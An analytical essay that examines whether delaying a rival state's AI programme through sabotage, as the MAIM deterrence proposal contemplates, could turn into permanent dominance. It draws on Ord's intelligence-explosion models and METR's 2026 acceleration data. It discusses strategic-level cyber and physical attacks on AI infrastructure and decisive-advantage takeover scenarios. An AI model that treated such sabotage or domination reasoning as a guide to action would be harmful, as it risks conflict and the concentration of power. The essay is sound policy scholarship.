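# Compounding AI leads and why delaying a rival may amount to permanent dominance

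## The claim that a short delay could decide an AI race

A compounding lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is one that widens because the state with the better AI systems uses them to build the next ones sooner than its rival can. If leads behave this way, a delay does more damage than it would in most industries. A car factory that stands idle for six months loses six months of production, but an AI programme also loses the tools it would have built in that time, so it progresses more slowly in every month that follows. A short delay might then decide which of two states permanently dominates the other, even if whoever caused the delay wanted only a pause.

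The claim matters for policy because some prominent strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI programmes and defend such sabotage as a way to keep the peace.

### The rivals and what they are building

The main rivals are the United States and China. The gap between them is small. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat an estimate from two of their critics that puts it at months. Russia is too far behind to compete. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that this may give Russia more reason than China to attack other countries' programmes.

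Competitors in an AI race might be pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

In the United States, officials and advisers talk openly of an AI race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a commission that advises Congress called in 2024 for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Donald Trump has since proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence, at least not yet. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that AGI is rising on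 Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

A country's AI programme here means everything it uses to build its most capable AI systems. The computing runs on specialised chips, which companies install in very large numbers in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Developers use these chips to train a model, which is a huge set of numbers that they adjust using data. Researchers and engineers devise the methods, and AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering, which Rendall and colleagues read as arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. In the United States, private companies own most of this, so "the American programme" has no single leader. Delaney still treats it as one actor,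 reasoning that Washington would take a larger role once another state began attacking.

Frontier AI development is vulnerable to disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

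### Why a state might attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might start a war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. One attack can serve both purposes, and the attacked state may be unable to tell which the attacker had in mind.

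Most of the literature discusses denial as the motive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says other governments might fear "trampling," in which the United States, as sole owner of very powerful AI, would use it to undermine their countries' survival. A government with that fear could consider even the risk of nuclear escalation acceptable. States that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars, which are meant to prevent a future shift of power rather than an imminent attack.

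In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain attack was about such centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. By that account, Iran was targeting services already in use, and nothing in it suggests an attempt to slow the development of better AI. The attacks are therefore good evidence that states will target data centres, but not that they will do so to delay a rival's research.

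Attacks of that second kind have so far been discussed but not carried out. A CNAS report recommended in August 2026 that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. But OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, described the report as suggesting military strikes and noted that it was widely criticised as reckless.

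### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes the best-known case for sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage.

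The argument considers a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival loses control of what it builds, the watching state is in danger along with everyone else. If the rival keeps control, it gains what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly. They think this monopoly would grow, as *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a critique by Wildeford and Delaney, summarises, because the first state to reach superintelligence would use its initial advantage to create still more powerful AI and to improve its cyber offence and defence. On this argument, either outcome threatens the watching state's survival, so it will not wait, and a state that can foresee this response has a reason not to bid for superintelligence at all.

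The trigger for disruption, as first stated, is broad. In answering critics, Hendrycks and Khoja tie it to "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than the AI-assisted research people do now. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on their own. They do not want to draw the line too exactly, since ambiguity can also deter, but they concede that a threat tied to a word as loose as "AGI" would not shape anyone's behaviour.

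The attacks escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, which are a last resort. The order matters to the theory because a mild attack is supposed to serve as a warning that the rival has crossed a line, and to leave time to negotiate before anything worse happens.

Despite the similar names, nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but argue that it doesn't weaken their case. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks it weakens the case greatly. In his view, the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM makes striking first the rule.

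Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version published in Time the same week, they instead expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Delaney splits the proposal into a description (states will hold one another back this way) and a recommendation (they should, because it is the safest route available). Analysts disagree widely about how likely such sabotage is.

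There is less disagreement that a successful attack would cause delay. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off a destabilising superintelligence project for some years, until states have something more verifiable to rely on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find it implausible that such a regime would permanently halt AI progress, though it might temporarily slow the most advanced systems. For his estimates, Delaney counts sabotage as having occurred if it sets American development back by at least six months.

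### From defence to dominance

A slowing strike is a cyber or physical attack whose stated aim is to delay a rival state's AI programme, rather than to end the programme or defeat the state. Either the attacking state or the target state may be ahead before the strike. An attacker that is behind must cancel the target's lead before it can gain one of its own.

MAIM's defenders present such a strike as protection against dominance. When RAND researchers objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI was unilateral and coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the researchers had mistaken self-defence for aggression, because the coercive act is the bid for total dominance and sabotage is meant to keep some balance of power.

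MAIM rests on the idea that a lead in AI is worth fighting over because it compounds. A state can get ahead by speeding up its own programme or by slowing down a rival's, and if leads compound, one gained through sabotage should compound like any other. The argument has five premises.

1. AI progress compounds: better AI makes the next improvement come faster or larger.
2. A delay therefore opens a gap between attacker and target that goes on growing after the strike is over.
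3. The target cannot close the gap, whether by building, buying, copying or stealing.
4. The gap becomes power over the target.
5. The attacker cannot bind itself in advance not to use that power.

If all five hold, delaying the target amounts to dominating it permanently.

Most parts of this argument are already in the literature, usually in arguments about who will reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." Delaney describes how a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one side automates its AI research, and adds that the leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI development. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a dominant state could consolidate its gains by eliminating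 or limiting a rival's programme. In both accounts the leader uses sabotage to keep a lead it already has, whereas in the five premises sabotage creates the lead.

In its strongest form, the fourth premise is that the attacker gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an edge large enough to allow complete world domination. The fifth premise is more about politics than technology. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise made before dominance that would still be binding afterwards. Both are discussing a state that races ahead, but a state that strikes and then pulls ahead faces the same difficulty, and it must also reassure a rival it has just attacked.

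The list assumes that the attacker keeps building while the target repairs. If both stopped, the strike would open no gap. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, and that sabotaging while racing would likely provoke escalation. However, MAIM as first presented does not require the saboteur to stop building. The article in Time calls MAIM a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and pairs it with tighter controls on chip exports and a push for American competitiveness, so a Chinese reader could understandably conclude that its purpose goes beyond self-defence.

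The argument also holds if the attacker is honest about its aims. A government might strike only to secure a six-month pause, yet some years later have a degree of power over the target that it never planned to have. By then, its leaders or their ambitions may have changed.

The argument needs every step to hold, and if any step fails, the conclusion is weaker. If the target can catch up, a strike that slows its AI development sets it back for only some years. If the target cannot catch up but the gap gives the attacker no power over it, perhaps because its nuclear weapons still deter the attacker, it is poorer and less advanced but not dominated. If the attacker can bind itself not to exploit its lead, it has the means to dominate the target but no prospect of using them.

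### True premises and believed premises

The five premises are claims about AI, economics, weapons and bargaining. How a target interprets a strike depends on whether its leaders believe those claims, and they may be wrong either way. Mazarr considers the sudden, all-or-nothing version of the danger unrealistic but grants that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace the race to expectations of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", and such expectations can drive a race even if the advantage doesn't exist.

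A target that wrongly accepts the argument that a short delay could decide the race may go to war over a setback from which it would have recovered. If it wrongly rejects the argument, it may respond to the strike only by protesting and rebuilding, and discover too late that it has lost its independence.

Belief also affects how MAIM's escalation ladder works, because a mild attack can serve as a warning only if the target sees it as mild. A government that accepts all five premises would see a six-month delay as the first stage of permanent subordination, so it would not be reassured to hear that the attacker only wanted to slow things down. The attacker's own justification makes this fear harder to dispel. It struck because it thought a rival's lead in AI would become intolerable, and the target can reason the same way about the lead that the strike has just created.

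## What it means for AI progress to compound

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines could speed up their own development. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

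Good's argument shows that a loop could start, but not how far it would go. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but even an endless series would end up only about a fifth more capable than the first machine. For an explosion, the gains must hold up from one generation to the next, or the generations must come faster.

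### One turn of the loop

In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Ord describes thousands of researchers and AI systems now working together to improve AI, with AI taking over coding and simple experiments first. He contrasts this with an older picture of recursive self-improvement, in which a single program repeatedly rewrites its own source code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene.

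In rough outline, one turn of this loop starts when researchers and AI agents think of a change to a model's design, data or training. They write the code and test the change in small experiments. They put the changes that work into a large training run, then use the resulting model to help look for the next change.

Several such loops run at once, at very different speeds. AI can redesign the software that lets a model use tools, and one cycle of that loop may take seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord doubts that the fastest loops would get far by themselves, because each one improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

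### The growth equation

Recent attempts to model the loop often start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much progress speeds up as the AI improves. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

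| Value of r | Path of A | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | Twice as long |
| 0.5 | Quadratic curve | About 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | The same |
| 1.2 | Hyperbola | About 13% shorter |
| 2 | Hyperbola | Half as long |

If r is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is below 0, progress slows even in absolute terms. If r is exactly 1, capability grows at a constant percentage rate, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Capability then passes every finite level before a certain date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the word has only that meaning here.

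Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use hyperbolic models usually expect them to fit for a while and then break down, just as exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola could still be a good guide across a very large range of capabilities.

The argument's first premise, that AI progress compounds, requires only that r be above 0, while an intelligence explosion in this model requires r above 1. Evidence that progress compounds is therefore not necessarily evidence for an intelligence explosion.

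### Where the exponent comes from

The usual derivation begins with a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, new ideas come from research labour, L:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only about 41%, because some of them pursue the same ideas or get in one another's way. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so each further percentage gain takes more work.

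When people do the research, better technology does not by itself produce more researchers. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows over time. In Jones's model, growth continues because the population, and with it the research workforce, keeps growing.

Automated research changes what L means. If AI systems do the work, the amount of labour is the computing power given to them, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which they turn computing into research, A. So L = CA, and a developer that doubles the efficiency of its AI gets twice the workforce from the same chips. Substituting CA for L gives:

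dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δ × C^λ is just a constant, k, and the equation has its original form with r = 1 + λ − β. Automation has added λ to the exponent. (Destroying computing power, as a slowing strike might, lowers k and leaves r alone.)

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of k × A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.41 and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.81, so growth ends up about 15% faster. If β is 0.7 instead, the second multiplier falls to 0.62 and growth ends up about 13% slower. A modest difference in λ or β can therefore determine whether growth speeds up or slows down.

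The model's simplifications could make it either understate or overstate how fast AI progress compounds. Because A is efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally clever workers. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes its successors more intelligent. But the model also assumes that AI does all the research and that computing power is needed only to run these AI researchers. In real laboratories, the same chips also have to run experiments, and much of the case against an explosion concerns this additional demand for computing power.

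### Why it matters that the loop runs in steps

Ord's August 2026 paper corrects the standard equation, in which an improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a developer has to finish an improvement before anyone can use it, so capability rises in steps. Ord calls the time needed to complete one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time".

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are. For example, suppose the gain at each turn equals A squared. In the continuous equation this is the case r = 2, where A becomes infinite at a finite date. With a minimum generation time, A grows doubly exponentially instead, meaning that the exponent itself rises exponentially.

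Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirement. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the successive generation times, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the gains. Then A goes to infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the times taken by successive turns of the loop add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many turns before any given date. If the gains from those turns have a finite total, A has a ceiling however many turns the loop completes. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many turns fit into a finite period and carry A past every level.

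Ord uses two examples to show that the size of the gains matters little. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation time is instead 1/n^1.01, which shrinks very slightly faster, the total is finite, and a singularity follows even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

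The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AIs take over the research that sustains this, and their first doubling takes two years. They then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, an infinite number of doublings would be complete within four years. This is the r = 2 row of the table, and it still holds after Ord's correction because the generation time shrinks to zero.

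Now suppose, in the same example, that no doubling can take less than three months. After three years and nine months, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold improvement every year. This is very rapid, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is very likely, since almost any way of improving AI takes some minimum amount of time. With such a floor, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time becomes the default, though it is rare in the standard equation. He sketches how an explosion might go. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human research sustains. Automation then shortens the generation time, and the growth rate climbs until the generation time reaches its floor. Growth settles at a much higher exponential rate, and progress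 finally levels off as the AI approaches some limit. In this account, the explosion is the shift from slow to fast exponential growth. For a rival state, the size of that jump probably matters more than whether the curve has a vertical asymptote.

The correction also affects what observers should look for. Suppose a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, the measure would grow fast but remain finite, although under the standard equation it would look like a hyperbola heading for a singularity. He therefore suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

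### What the 2026 evidence measures

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

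They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

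METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

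This is good evidence for compounding in the weak sense, at one company. Outsiders must take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The result also went against some informed expectations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a survey of reactions, reports that one well-known forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

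The assessment still does not measure r. Estimating r requires knowing how the speed of progress changes as capability rises while computing power stays the same. METR compared the average speed in one period with that in an earlier one, and computing power was growing throughout. The factor of two could reflect either a single jump from one steady pace to another or a pace that is still quickening.

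There is a further difficulty with units. Ord's example is chess, where players' ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line by rating and roughly exponentially by strength, so the same history gives an r of 0 on one scale and 1 on the other. Benchmark indices have no agreed natural scale either, and a faster rise in such an index does not translate directly into a value of r. (Whether growth heads for a singularity is a sturdier question, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.)

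METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR updated the plot in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

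A steady doubling time means that the time horizon is growing exponentially, but it does not show that AI research as a whole is. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, that time goes to infinity, but its success rate has only reached 100%. Similarly, an AI system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's collection without error, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Time horizons also measure a duration, not the speed of the research loop, so Ord doubts that rising time horizons imply rapidly falling generation times.

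Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. To estimate this share, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader placed it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

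By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous. The rise is striking even after some discount for the fact that Anthropic's own model did the grading. But the 26% measures an input to research, and a laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and progress no faster if the slow steps were among the other three-quarters.

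### How much labour a doubling takes

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to work backwards from METR's result to how much extra research labour AI must be supplying. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation gives rough numbers for how strongly each link of the loop passes on a gain.

AI capability grows partly because developers use more computing power for training and partly because they find better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress has accelerated, it must have more than doubled in speed for total progress to double. If the two contributed equally before, algorithmic progress would need to be three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

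Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with progress depending on the square root of each. Experiments did not speed up, so labour must have risen about four to nine times to make progress two to three times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's best guess is that the current boost to labour is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

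If this is right, AI has multiplied effective research labour by about ten but progress by only about two. The loop could still accelerate, provided that each improvement in the models keeps producing a much larger improvement in the labour they supply, which seems to be roughly what happened over the past year. But the square root is Cotra's assumption, not a finding, so we can't determine r from this calculation either.

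### Doubts about an explosion

Ord does not expect recursive self-improvement to set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. One reason he gives in his interview with 80,000 Hours is that writing code may not be what limits AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice which conceptual problems matter, and occasionally invent a new kind of system. He thinks current AI has not shown these abilities.

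METR's November update gives this doubt some support. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which takes research judgment, and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way developers train models may be the cause. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever succeeds when a model practises tasks, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

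This objection does not settle the matter, because much AI research can be checked, for example by measuring whether a change makes training cheaper. Ord himself says that much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small, measurable improvements, which current models may be able to supply, or from rare creative ideas. The past year at Anthropic suggests that small improvements can at least double the speed of research, but how much more they can increase it is unknown.

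Another objection is that a shortage of computing power would limit progress. If research needs both labour and experiments, and one cannot replace the other, a large increase in AI labour will mostly be held up by a lack of chips. Tom Davidson, who has written widely on intelligence explosions, disputes the strongest version of this view in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He argues that if it were right, extra labour would have made little difference while computing power kept growing at the same rate, yet progress doubled. He concludes that a milder version, in which the shortage starts to limit progress somewhat later, remains plausible and always was the better view. Many good algorithms may also work, or be discoverable, only at larger scales of training, in which case more labour could not replace more chips.

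Davidson's reply depends on METR being right that most of the acceleration came from AI labour. He argues that if AI labour did not cause the speed-up, something else must have made progress easier, such as the gains from reinforcement learning. In that case, research effort must yield more than people thought, which strengthens a different link in the same loop. This seems right, but a one-off gain from a new training method would speed up progress for a time without making the loop permanently stronger.

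The need to train each new model might also hold back an explosion. If every turn of the loop includes a training run lasting months, the generation time cannot fall very far. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replied in 2025, in an argument Ord discusses, that AI systems could work on shortening training, so that each generation would take slightly less time to build than the last. If these improvements came fast enough and never ran out, the generation times would meet the first condition of Ord's theorem. Eth and Davidson do not claim that the improvements would never run out, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum. Their argument therefore shows that training runs do not rule out acceleration, but it does not establish that a singularity would follow.

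Finally, progress may level off because the AI approaches a limit. Ord lists several that it would reach well before any ultimate limit of intelligence: the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, or a shortage of data about subjects that people rarely write down. The growing complexity of the systems could stop progress even earlier. Nobody knows how far above today's models these limits lie. An explosion could continue for a long time if the nearest limit is a thousandfold improvement away, but if it is only threefold away, the growth may be too small to count as an explosion.

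Measurements are unlikely to show in advance whether growth is heading for a singularity. That depends on how the feedback loop behaves over its whole future course, so in Ord's view no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude a singularity. Small differences in r near 1 also lead to very different futures, and the available measures of capability are rough. Davidson found an explosion moderately more likely after reading METR's assessment, but still calls one "far from inevitable".

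However, much of the danger of an explosion does not require one. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, which would leave the shape of the growth curve unchanged but fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year. At that speed, a programme that stopped for six months would miss progress that used to take five years.

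## How a delay changes the gap between rivals

A programme that pauses for six months resumes six months behind where it would otherwise have been. Whether its rival's lead then keeps growing depends on how one measures it.

There are three common measures of the gap between rivals. The time lag is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. The absolute difference is the leader's capability minus the follower's.

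These measures can move in different directions. Suppose the leader scores 40 on some scale and the follower scores 10, and a year later they score 100 and 50. The lead has shrunk as a ratio, from 4 to 2, but grown as a difference, from 30 to 50, and the lag may not have changed.

Public estimates of the gap between the United States and China mix these measures. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag at up to nine months. A month earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. The two figures could both be right. If the best models' scores were rising by half a percentage point a month, a three-point gap would equal a lag of six months.

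### A six-month pause under different growth laws

In the simplest case, an attacker and a target start level at month 0, have the same resources, follow the same growth path and learn nothing from each other. The attacker's strike stops the target completely for d months, after which the target resumes where it stopped. The attacker keeps building throughout.

The target then repeats the attacker's history d months late. If the attacker's capability at month t is A(t), the target's is A(t − d). The time lag therefore stays at d months under any growth law.

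The ratio A(t)/A(t − d) depends on the growth law. The table gives illustrative values, not forecasts, for a six-month pause.

| Growth law | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (r = 0.5), quadrupling in the first year | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Exponential (r = 1), doubling every 3.6 months | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| S-curve that starts like the exponential and levels off at 100 times the starting level | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
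| Hyperbola (r = 2) that goes to infinity at month 24 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Under exponential growth with a doubling time of D months, delaying a rival by d months keeps the attacker d/D doublings ahead, a ratio of 2^(d/D). Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that time horizons on their largely software tasks doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month delay puts the attacker 1.67 doublings ahead, a ratio of about 3.2. The ratio then stays constant, but the absolute difference doubles every 3.6 months. If both sides start at 1, the difference is about 7 at month 12 and about 70 at month 24.

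The ratio is also very sensitive to the pace of progress. Halving the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8 would square it, so the same six-month lag would give about 10 instead of 3.2.

Under hyperbolic growth with r = 2, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left before the attacker's asymptote, the date at which the model sends its capability to infinity. The target's asymptote comes d months later, so the ratio is:

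1 + d / (months left before the attacker's asymptote)

With 12 months left the ratio is 1.5, with six months left it is 2, and with one month left it is 7. The lag is still six months, but capability grows far more in six months near the end than it does earlier.

For most of the two years, though, this hyperbola harms the target less than the exponential does. It takes 12 months to double for the first time, and its ratio passes 3.2 only after about 21 months. A government that expects an explosion might therefore see little sign of a widening gap until very late.

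If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio falls back towards 1 even though the target never makes up the lost time. Under quadratic growth, for example, progress compounds and the absolute difference keeps rising, but the ratio still falls because the attacker is further along and so grows more slowly in percentage terms than the target.

In general, the absolute difference grows if r is above 0, but the ratio grows only if r is above 1. The argument's second premise, that the gap keeps growing after the strike is over, therefore depends on how the gap is measured. Measured in months, the gap does not grow in this simple case. Measured as a ratio, it grows only if AI progress meets the basic model's condition for an intelligence explosion, r above 1, and nobody has established that it does. However, a constant ratio of 3.2 would still be a lasting handicap.

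*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, draws the same contrast for national economies. If countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change, but if they follow the same hyperbolic path, the country that starts larger makes up an ever greater share of the world economy. The essay presents this as a simplified case without trade or copying, and treats copying as the most serious objection to it.

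Ord similarly argues that recursive self-improvement in AI would widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But he also expects any acceleration to end at some minimum generation time, and the ratio of the two systems' capabilities would then stop rising. Suppose capability at first doubles every 12 months, and growth then speeds up until capability doubles every three months and stays at that pace. The ratio for a six-month lag would rise from 1.4 to 4 and stay there.

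If both sides approach the same ceiling, the ratio returns to 1. In the S-curve example, it falls to 1.2 by month 36. Forethought also expects a country far ahead on technology to eventually reach the limits of what is possible and stop growing, which would let the others catch up. The lead would matter only for what the leader had done with it before then.

### How much a ratio of 3.2 tells us

In the model of automated research, A is efficiency, so a ratio of 3.2 means that the attacker gets 3.2 times as much research labour from the same chips. But the 3.6-month doubling time comes from measurements of time horizons, not efficiency. For time horizons, the same ratio means that when the target's best model succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks, the attacker's best model succeeds at half of 32-hour tasks.

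It is hard to say how large that difference is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold. The same ratio could therefore describe a small gap in one range and a large gap in another. This is the problem of units again, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it affects every measure of AI capability.

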